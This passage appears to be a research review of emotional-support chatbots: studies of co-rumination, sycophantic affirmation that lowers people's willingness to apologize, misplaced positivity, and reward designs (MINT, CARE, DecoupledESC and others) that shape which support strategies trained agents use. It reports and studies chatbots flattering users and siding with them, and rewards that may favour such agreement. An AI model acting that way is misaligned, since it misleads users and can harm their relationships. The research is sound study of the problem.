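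Nils and Rimé cite one earlier film experiment, by Stephen Lepore and colleagues in 2004, that also varied how the listener responded. Only people whose listener questioned their view of the film recovered better than people who didn't talk at all; those with a supportive listener did not. The challenge was probably gentle here too, since the study's title begins "It's not that bad".

Studies of events from people's own lives have been less encouraging. When people talked to an experimenter about such an event, whether they focused on facts or feelings made no difference to their recovery, although they said the talk had helped. But these studies compared ways of telling the story and didn't test whether a new perspective from the listener would help.

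*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a chatbot that brings up a specific painful belief, offers an interpretation that contradicts it, and checks whether the user's emotional response has changed. A week after a single session, users were less distressed than people who had only answered questionnaires, and a smaller advantage remained after a month. This is evidence that the benefit of a new perspective can last, but because the comparison group had no conversation, a chatbot that only sympathized might have done just as well.

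### Co-rumination

Friends can also comfort each other in ways that prolong a problem. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described this as co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly go over the same problems and dwell on the bad feelings. People who do it more tend to have closer friendships but also more depression. Depressed people may have more to talk about, so the link doesn't prove that the talking harms them. With a chatbot available at any hour, the habit is no longer limited by another person's patience.

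Chi and colleagues used co-rumination as a model for what might go wrong in GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts, half of them venting and half requests for advice. They measured endorsement by whether a reply agreed with the user's account of why something happened, agreed with the user's moral judgement of other people, or intensified the emotion. Each of these appeared in 19% to 40% of replies, while each kind of soothing appeared in at least 80%.

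Endorsement and soothing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a reply can be very comforting without taking the user's side. Rewarding comfort therefore doesn't have to increase endorsement, though it could if the simulated user enjoys agreement. Venting posts drew more endorsement than posts asking for advice, and most of that difference remained after Chi and colleagues adjusted for the posts' length, topic and negativity. When they told the model to act as a friend, the additional endorsement was mostly calm agreement, and the model didn't intensify emotions more often than when it acted as a therapist.

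Calm agreement is easy to miss. By majority vote, ordinary raters spotted only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). The trained raters also had trouble identifying endorsement, with a kappa of only 0.40.

The study covers only the first reply to each post, but co-rumination takes repeated conversations. It also didn't measure how users felt or behaved afterwards. It shows that one element of co-rumination is present and hard to notice, but not that chatbots keep people unhappy.

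### Chatbots that take the user's side

The evidence that endorsement changes how people judge a quarrel is stronger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version affirmed what they had done and the other disapproved.

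People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a written dilemma. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. Yet people rated the affirming replies as better and were more willing to return for advice.

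Part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found could come from disapproval making people more apologetic, rather than from validation such as "You did what was right for you" making a user less likely to text Maya an apology. Their study had no neutral chatbot to separate the two effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one.

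The two results are compatible because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right. Together they suggest that losing a chatbot's disapproval may matter at least as much as gaining its praise. If so, how much a user loses through reward training depends on how often the agent disagreed with people beforehand. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 existing models on Reddit conflicts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Reward training could therefore remove only a limited amount of disagreement from many agents.

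Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* describes an experiment by Hall and Hart that points to the same conclusion. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who used the challenging one wrote longer, more developed replies and felt they had learned more. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one. Longer replies don't necessarily mean that people benefited, though, because people also write more when they are defending themselves.

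All these chatbots affirmed people's views or actions, but validation also includes reflecting feelings, as in "You sound hurt", which takes no position on who was right. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so warmth probably doesn't cause the harm. None of these experiments tested reflection of feelings separately. The results apply to reward-trained agents only to the extent that their additional validation takes the user's side, and RLVER's published counts don't show how much of the increase in deep empathy was agreement.

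### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it four times a week for three weeks, choosing from topics where easy agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

After their conversations, people with the affirming chatbot felt better and more understood than people with the neutral or challenging one, and intended more strongly to act on its advice. A reward based on mood at the end of the chat would have favoured affirmation. But over the three weeks, the affirming chatbot's effect on emotional wellbeing was no different from that of the other two.

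People who used the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people who used the neutral chatbot. They spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think these users found friends and family less satisfying by comparison, because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This is plausible, but the measure of satisfaction was exploratory, and the affirming chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them.

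Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to remove any remaining validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Ordinary chatbots probably use more validating language than this version did. Reward training could therefore change an ordinary agent by less than the difference between the neutral and affirming versions, and the social harm could also be smaller.

### Positivity that misses the mark

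Validation can also fail because it doesn't match how serious the problem is. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) distinguish three kinds of supportive replies that fail. Dismissive replies imply that the person is overreacting. Minimizing replies play the problem down, often with generic tips, as in "Everyone goes through this. Try drinking more water and walking daily." Unrealistic replies promise too much, such as that everything will work out if the person just believes in themselves more.

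Almajed and ALdayel collected 745 Reddit posts, each with one human reply and one from a language model, and had two annotators label every reply. Models produced more misplaced positivity than people did, particularly in response to grief and anxiety. The labels are least reliable for these severe problems, where average kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.88 for the milder ones. The labels also record the annotators' judgments, which the person who wrote the post may not have shared.

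Under ESConv's labels, "Everyone goes through this" would count as affirmation and reassurance, so an agent that reassures more after training could be minimizing users' problems more. However, the tips about water and walking are advice, and users would be better off without them. A fall in the share of suggestions therefore leaves people worse off only if the suggestions were useful.

### When advice and challenge don't help

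According to the optimal matching model, which the psychologist Carolyn Cutrona helped to develop, advice and information suit problems people can change, while comfort suits those they can't. The user can still apologize to Maya, so a suggestion might help. If Maya had died the week after the row, the user would need comfort far more than advice.

In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI-written reframes, people's emotional intensity fell by an average of 1.39 points on a ten-point scale after they received a reframe, and 75% of them reported some decrease. But one participant's main difficulty was outside his control, and he dismissed the AI's suggestion that he could find ways to stay connected and supported as "empty talk". Sympathy would probably have helped him more. Asking a question or two first would probably have helped too, since the AI didn't have enough context to recognize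 that its suggestion was useless to him.

Even advice that people take may not do them much good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, but the trial found no significant long-term effect on wellbeing compared with casual conversation. On this evidence, an agent could advise less without making its users noticeably unhappier. Wellbeing is a broad measure, though, and advice could help someone repair a friendship without raising their score.

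People also differ in what they want. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose one to continue with. Although 54.6% chose the affirming one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best, nearly half preferred one of the other two. In a separate survey, people said they wanted comfort and recognition much more from friends and family than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. Developers who assume that users mainly want validation from a chatbot may be wrong about many of them.

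Nils and Rimé point out that right after an upsetting event, people usually want comfort and aren't ready to look at things differently, so they suggest that a listener should comfort first and offer a new perspective later. Li and colleagues' counselling data fit this, since clients reacted badly to challenges more often than to support. Feeling understood may also make people more willing to act. In the three-week trial, people with the affirming chatbot had the strongest intention to follow its advice, but that advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from the other chatbots.

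Validation and advice can work well together in a single reply. *Empathy on Demand* tested replies to people who had experienced verbal harassment. Those who read a language model's reply felt more heard than those who read a human expert's (5.43 against 4.15) and more able to cope (5.45 against 3.83). The models' replies contained several times as many coping strategies as the human ones, so the extra advice evidently didn't stop people from feeling heard. Participants gave these ratings right after reading, so the ratings don't show whether anyone used the strategies.

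Some upsets need only relief. If a stranger was rude to the user on the bus, there may be no misunderstanding to clear up and nobody to apologize to. An agent that spent five turns exploring the incident would only prolong the upset.

### What researchers checked later

Many of these results come from the end of a conversation, and fewer from days or weeks later.

| Outcome | Source | When measured |
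|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, willingness to repair a conflict | Cheng and colleagues | Right after the chat or reply |
| Blaming the other person, taking their perspective | Ibrahim and colleagues | Right after one chat |
| Liking the chatbot, feeling that one learned | Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Right after the chat |
| Feeling heard and able to cope | *Empathy on Demand* | Right after reading |
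| Emotional intensity after a reframe | *Rewriting the Self* | Right after the reframe |
| Upset about a film, closeness, loneliness | Nils and Rimé | Right after the talk and two days later |
| Distress about a breakup | *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | After a week and a month |
| Wellbeing, satisfaction with social contact | Ibrahim and colleagues | Over three weeks |
| Following advice, wellbeing | Luettgau and colleagues | After the discussion, over the longer term |

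None of these studies reports whether people in a real quarrel made up. Willingness to apologize is the nearest measure, but a person who refuses at the end of a chat may feel differently the next morning. The later measurements also gave the mildest results. A new perspective still helped after two days, and affirmation slightly reduced satisfaction with other people over three weeks but didn't lower wellbeing.

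The chatbots in the experiments on affirmation got their styles from prompts, not from training on a distress-reduction reward, which probably made them more extreme than a trained agent would be. None of the experiments varied how many questions a chatbot asked. The case that fewer questions harm people therefore rests mostly on the argument that an agent needs to know the situation before it can help, plus individual examples such as the man who got "empty talk".

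### One reply, two users

Suppose two people, Ben and Clare, have each had the row with Maya. They send the agent the same message and both rate their distress at 8 out of 10. The agent answers both, "That sounds really hurtful, and anyone would feel stung by it. You're obviously a loyal friend."

Ben already knows he has borrowed the car too often, and he means to apologize once Maya has calmed down. Tonight he only wants to stop replaying the call, because he has an exam in the morning. The reply helps him sleep, and he calls Maya the next afternoon. Pointing out his part in the quarrel would have told him nothing new and might have kept him awake.

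Clare thinks Maya was being spiteful, even though two other friends have made the same complaint about Clare this year. She takes the reply as confirmation and waits for Maya to apologize, and a month later they still aren't speaking.

Both users end the chat rating their distress at 4, so the agent gets the same reward for each. The agent could have told them apart by asking, "What did you make of what she said?" Ben would have admitted that Maya had a point, and Clare would have said that Maya was jealous. The agent could then have left Ben in peace and gently brought up the car with Clare.

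Suppose asking the question reduces each user's relief by one point, but leads someone like Clare to a reconciliation worth ten points. Asking everyone is then worthwhile if more than one user in ten is like Clare. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably differs between an app for exam stress and one for relationship trouble. A reward measured only up to the end of the chat would penalize the question in either app.

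## Rewards designed to keep a wider mix

Developers who worry that a reward for relief will crowd out questions and advice can change the reward in three ways. They can score something other than the user's mood, give a question credit for a good suggestion that comes several turns later, or reward the agent for varying its strategies. The first change doesn't guarantee more questions. When CSTPO gave a practical plan the same weight as the user's mood, the share of questions still fell by six percentage points.

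Researchers have mostly tried designs that replace the mood reward entirely. Their results are good evidence of how other rewards change the mix, but weaker evidence of how to fix the mood reward itself.

### A bonus for changing tactics

In April 2026, Zhan and colleagues introduced MINT, a training method that changes both the target and the spread. Its reward has a quality part and a novelty part. The quality part comes from a model that learned from more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies to predict which reply in a pair is better. For the novelty part, an automatic tagger labels each sentence with the ten tactics. If *q*ₖ is the share of tactic *k* in the new reply and *p*ₖ its share in the supporter's previous turn, the bonus is

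D = Σ *q*ₖ log(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ),

up to a maximum of 5. Zhan and colleagues add 0.1 to every tactic's count first, so that no share is zero.

Suppose the agent's last message to the user who fell out with Maya had one validating sentence and one sentence of advice. A reply with the same two tactics gets no bonus, validation plus a question gets 0.80, and a paraphrase plus a question gets 1.60. The formula doesn't account for what the user needs. If the user has just asked, "What exactly should I text her?", more advice is the right answer, but it gets a smaller bonus than a change of subject. The quality score can only partly make up for this, because the method rescales the quality score and the bonus to run from 0 to 1 within each group of eight candidate replies and then adds them.

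The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, the larger of two small models. Stickiness is the chance that a tactic used in one turn is used again in the next. A judge model gave the other scores, from 1 to 5.

| Training | Validating feelings | Encouraging elaboration | Unsolicited advice | Overall empathy | Tactics per turn | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 1.64 | 2.01 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
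| Quality only | 4.58 | 4.85 | 1.73 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Quality and novelty | 4.11 | 4.86 | 1.11 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and breadth within a turn | 4.12 | 3.23 | 2.70 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |

Compared with the untrained model, the agent with the novelty bonus gave 44.8% less unsolicited advice on this scale and encouraged elaboration 196.3% more, though the quality reward alone produced almost all of the gain in elaboration. So reward training doesn't have to suppress exploration. But the quality reward reflects judgments about good counselling, and a reward for the user's mood might not have the same effect.

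The quality reward also increased validation. The agent's replies grew from 75 words to 205, which left room for both validating and exploring. Adding the novelty bonus reversed part of the increase in validation and cut unsolicited advice much further.

Longer replies also explain most of the rise in stickiness under the quality reward. An agent that picked 6.58 of the ten tactics at random each turn would have a stickiness of about 0.66, close to the observed 0.67. The agent trained with the novelty bonus used about as many tactics per turn as the untrained model, so random choice would give about 0.47 for both. The untrained model's stickiness was above that level, and the trained agent's was slightly below it. On the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, stickiness was 0.51 both before and after training with the bonus.

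A prompt can reduce repetition without any training. When Zhan and colleagues told the untrained models which tactics had appeared in earlier turns and asked them to favour the unused ones, stickiness fell to 0.40 in both models. But encouragement to elaborate rose only to 1.93 in the larger model. The counselling reward seems to matter much more than variety for getting an agent to explore more.

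The judge's scores agreed moderately well with experts' ratings, but they don't measure how many questions the agent asked. The test also used fixed conversation histories in which a human supporter had written the earlier replies, so it doesn't show whether the agent would keep varying its tactics in a conversation shaped by its own replies. Zhan and colleagues did not run live tests because these would require people to share distressing experiences with the system.

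### More strategies in a single reply

The last row of the table comes from a version that rewarded a broad range of tactics within each reply, measured by the entropy of their shares. Overall empathy fell below that of the untrained model. The agent used almost nine of the ten tactics in every turn, including unnecessary ones. Its score for talking about itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23, and it gave more unsolicited advice than before. The user who fell out with Maya might get sympathy, three tips, some facts about friendship and a story about the agent's own quarrels in one message.

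Several strategies in one reply can still work if the situation calls for them. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, rewarded agents for using the same sequence of strategies as ESConv's human supporters at the same point in a chat. The reward is

1 − (edits needed to match the human sequence) / (length of the longer sequence).

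If the human reflected a feeling and then asked a question, an agent that reflects a feeling and then suggests something scores 0.5, because one of its two strategies would have to change to match the human's. An agent that uses both of the human's strategies but adds six more scores 0.25. This reward makes matching people's strategies the target, and it allows variety only where people showed it.

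Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of their method in 130 conversations with GPT-5, which played the user and judged whether the user's distress had eased enough. Reward training raised the number of successful conversations from 42 to 45 in one version and from 34 to 52 in the other. The share of replies that used more than one strategy also rose, to about 8% in both versions, still well below the human supporters' 18.9%.

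It is less certain how much the extra strategies themselves helped. Without reward training or a step for reasoning before replying, agents that could combine strategies succeeded in 23 and 21 conversations, compared with 18 for an agent limited to one strategy. Three annotators ranked the fully trained versions above the single-strategy agent, but that agent had neither the reasoning step nor the reward training. GPT-5, playing the supporter without any special training, succeeded in none of the 130 conversations, so success may partly depend on sounding like ESConv.

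The reward also carries over ESConv's gaps, including its lack of a label for challenge.

### Priorities that change during the conversation

CARE, a method published in September 2026, allows what counts as a good reply to change from turn to turn. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that reads the conversation so far and writes a fresh marking scheme, or rubric, for the next reply. The rubric gives weights to cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, which correspond to MICA's three kinds of need: understanding, recognition and moving forward. It also lists specific criteria under each. A judge model then scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is

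r = Σ *w*_d × (average score on the criteria for dimension *d*),

where the three weights *w*_d add up to 1.

In one published case, a parent sees a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, and the rubric gives affective empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and proactive 0.25. In another, a user has a leaking pipe and an unresponsive brother, and the affective and proactive weights are swapped. Suppose a sympathetic reply about Maya scores 0.9 for affective, 0.3 for cognitive and 0.1 for proactive empathy, while a suggestion to apologize scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The sympathetic reply scores slightly higher overall under the first set of weights (0.52 to 0.51), but the suggestion scores much higher under the second (0.63 to 0.36).

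CARE replaces the original reward in RLVER or MICA with a rubric score, so the simulated user's mood no longer contributes directly to the reward. Any wider mix of responses is a by-product of this change. CARE doesn't lengthen the reward horizon, because the judge scores each reply separately. A question that the rubric values can score highly before it has had any effect on the conversation.

All the agents in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SentientBench tests them with simulated users whose emotions change during the conversation, EQBench3 tests emotional intelligence through role-play and analysis, and EMPA scores how far a whole conversation improves a simulated user's state. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for every column except the last.

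| Agent | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA | EMPA with GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.1 | 42.5 | 15.4 | 23.0 |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 19.2 |
| RLVER with CARE | 91.4 | 55.9 | 95.8 | 38.4 |
| MICA | 79.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 25.4 |
| MICA with CARE | 87.4 | 57.5 | 94.8 | 36.7 |

RLVER rewards an agent for the mood of a simulated user much like the one in SentientBench, yet the agent did far better on SentientBench after training on CARE's rubrics. An agent evidently doesn't need a mood reward to improve a simulated user's mood. CARE also gives feedback on every turn, whereas RLVER scores only the end of the conversation, so some of the gain may come from better credit for individual replies. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the judge. On EMPA, CARE led MICA by 44 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and by 13 with GPT-5.5.

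Adapting the criteria mattered more than adapting the weights. The score on SentientBench fell from 91.4 to 64.2 with equal weights on the three kinds of empathy, and to 41.6 with changing weights but six fixed criteria. An agent may therefore learn more from criteria that describe good understanding in the quarrel with Maya than from a weight that makes understanding count for 40% of the score.

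CARE's effect on the mix depended on the method it was added to. MICA had relied mostly on paraphrasing, and with CARE it used more questions, reappraisal, information and praise, which the ten-tactic list calls "empowerment". RLVER moved from paraphrasing and advice toward reappraisal, with no reported increase in questions. More reappraisal doesn't clearly mean more challenge, because much reappraisal is consoling.

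All three judges also scored both agents with CARE lower for warmth on EQBench3 than RLVER and MICA, and higher for pragmatic support. People fear that a reward for relief will do the opposite. The change could be better for a user who needs to sort out a quarrel and worse for someone who is grieving.

The rubrics don't always favour exploration. The model that writes them first learned from existing emotional-support conversations, some between people and some between people and chatbots. A mapping counted questions in these conversations as cognitive empathy, validation as affective empathy and suggestions as proactive empathy. At that stage, the model gave cognitive empathy the most weight throughout a conversation. It then learned from about 2,800 pairs of replies in which people had chosen the one they preferred. After that, it gave affective empathy the most weight in early turns, and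 cognitive empathy overtook it only around turn 8. Proactive empathy stayed a minor component.

CARE's training conversations last eight turns, so on average the agent practised almost entirely under rubrics that put feelings first. ESConv's supporters, by contrast, asked most of their questions at the start. The people who compared replies seem to have liked early validation, and a reward trained on such choices can favour validation even though it doesn't take anyone's mood into account.

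The rubrics also capture those choices imperfectly. On 166 new pairs, a judge using the rubrics scored the reply people had preferred higher 59.4% of the time and lower 29.1% of the time. In a separate blind test, 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology compared replies from three agents. Excluding ties, they chose RLVER with CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. The annotators judged single replies to fixed conversations, and they weren't the people who had asked for help.

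### Values in place of mood

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between a mood target and a different target. They rewarded their agent for how often the values it was meant to strengthen, such as caring for others, appeared in the simulated user's next three messages. For each turn, they simulated what would follow two candidate replies, then used preference training to make the higher-scoring reply more likely and the other less likely. The comparison agent was trained in much the same way but scored with the four verdicts on the user's state that PPDPP uses, so the two agents differ mainly in their target.

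The value-trained and mood-trained agents had similar results. GPT-4o-mini rated the value-trained agent slightly higher for suggestions (4.80 against 4.74 out of 5) and for identifying the user's problem (4.90 against 4.85). Estimated distress at the end was also slightly lower with the value-trained agent (1.75 against 1.86). None of these differences was statistically significant. The agents were about level even at strengthening values, with the mood-trained agent winning 49% of comparisons that focused on the user's experience and 51% of those that focused on the supporter's contribution.

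One likely reason is that the training offered little choice between strategies. The two candidate replies differed in whether they drew on a Reddit-style comment, so training never compared a full range of strategies. Questions were also rare in the simulated conversations that the value-trained agent first learned to imitate, and a better reward can't do much to increase questioning if the agent hardly ever asks a question. Questions made up 2.4% of the original replies and 0.9% of the alternatives, compared with 20.9% of supporters' utterances in ESConv. Affirmation and suggestions together made up over three quarters of the original replies.

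Two therapists who co-authored the study read conversations with the value-trained agent. They praised it for validating users' difficulties and pointing out the positive side of their situations. They also thought it needed a deeper understanding of users' perspectives and circumstances, which more questions might have provided. GPT-4o-mini reviewed 40 of the agent's weaker conversations and flagged 23 as needing more exploration of the user's problems and 30 as needing more recognition of the user's strengths.

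The distress figures come from a model whose estimates correlated only weakly (0.345) with real help-seekers' ratings. The argument for values is that they should matter after the conversation, when the user decides whether to call Maya. Kim and colleagues didn't follow anyone up later, so their study didn't test this.

### Looking further ahead

Rewarding later outcomes addresses the problem of questions that help only later in the conversation. RLFF-ESC, the method in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs* (2025), takes this approach. *EmoLLM* (2026), which uses RLFF-ESC as a point of comparison, describes that method's reward as depending on simulated future outcomes of the interaction. For example, if the agent asks how the call with Maya ended, the question could get credit for a fitting suggestion that the agent makes only later in the simulated conversation.

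Looking ahead helps only if what the agent says now affects the simulated user's future. That is doubtful if the user cheers up as quickly as Hoang and colleagues' simulated patients did. A simulation that ends with the chat would still leave out the apology a week later.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, use look-ahead to decide which strategies an agent should prefer at each turn. Their method builds a tree of possible conversations. At each turn, one language model ranks eight strategies, another writes a reply using one of them, and a third answers as the user. The simulation then runs forward for several turns, and a judge model scores each of the supporter's turns as

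R = (E + I + H + αS) / 10 + b,

where E, I, H and S are grades for empathy, information, human-like language and choice of strategy, and α and b are constants that developers set. The average score over the simulated turns goes back to the original choice. A question can therefore score well because of the replies it makes possible, and a compliment can score badly because the conversation goes nowhere afterwards.

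Zhao and colleagues then train models on preference pairs, each matching a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring alternative from the same point in the conversation. This changes what is rewarded as well as the horizon, because the judge grades the supporter's replies rather than the user's mood. The search turned 100 conversations into 423, which had a more balanced mix of strategies than the originals. Compared with plain imitation, training on the pairs helped three small language models choose strategies more accurately and reduced their preference bias.

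Human evaluators partly agreed with the judge's preferences. In 100 pairs, they thought the preferred reply used the better strategy 61% of the time and the worse one 15% of the time. On empathy, they favored the preferred reply by only 46% to 33%. The rejected replies were also about a fifth shorter on average, so a model could learn to write longer replies as well as to choose better strategies.

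### Separating the strategy from the wording

Each pair in that method combines a strategy with a particular wording, so it is hard to tell whether the model should learn from the strategy or the wording. The user who fell out with Maya might get the clumsy question "Why would you do that?" when a tactful question would have been ideal. Rejecting the whole reply could teach the model to ask fewer questions, even though only the wording was at fault.

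*DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to choose the strategy and another to write the reply. The first learns from 21,370 pairs that contrast a human supporter's strategy with an unsuitable one. The second learns from 11,887 pairs in which the human's reply is better worded than the model's. Training toward agreement with the human supporters in the ESConv dataset also changes the mix of strategies. The method still optimizes one reply at a time, because neither model's training depends on what the user does next.

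The table gives preference bias, which is low when errors aren't skewed toward particular strategies, and accuracy (macro-F1) in matching the human's choice.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, bias | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, bias | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 8.1% | 1.03 | 14.1% |
| Imitation, one model | 0.31 | 20.3% | 0.26 | 20.0% |
| Preference training, one model | 0.30 | 19.0% | 0.28 | 19.9% |
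| Imitation, two models | 0.27 | 21.4% | 0.23 | 21.4% |
| Preference training, two models | 0.22 | 21.8% | 0.15 | 22.9% |

Most of the fall in bias came from imitating ESConv. Preference training with a single model hardly changed the bias, and that model came to rely heavily on questions. Preference training can therefore make an agent ask more questions, whereas people fear that a reward for relief will make it ask fewer. Separating the two tasks reduced bias further in both models.

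Zhang and colleagues attribute the single model's remaining bias to pairs with the right strategy but the wrong wording. Leaving out pairs that mixed a good part with a bad one lowered the bias to 0.26 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the training formula compares the two replies in a pair, so a strategy label that both share cancels out. If such pairs distort the choice of strategy, they probably do so indirectly, because the same parameters handle both strategy and wording.

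An agent can also have low bias and choose badly, because equally common errors in opposite directions cancel out. The least biased model in the table scored only 23% for accuracy. Some disagreement with the human is harmless, since several strategies may suit the same moment, but we can't tell from these scores how much is harmless.

The pairs for wording have their own bias, because they teach the model to avoid errors such as offering advice before acknowledging the user's feelings ("Try going for a walk") and changing the subject, as when a user says "I can't take it anymore" and the model asks, "What did you do today?" Training on these pairs probably adds sympathy to both suggestions and questions. Three licensed psychologists preferred the resulting replies to those of the single model for empathy, helpfulness, professionalism and fluency. A count of strategies would not show the added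 sympathy, because a question that opens with a sympathetic phrase still counts as a question.
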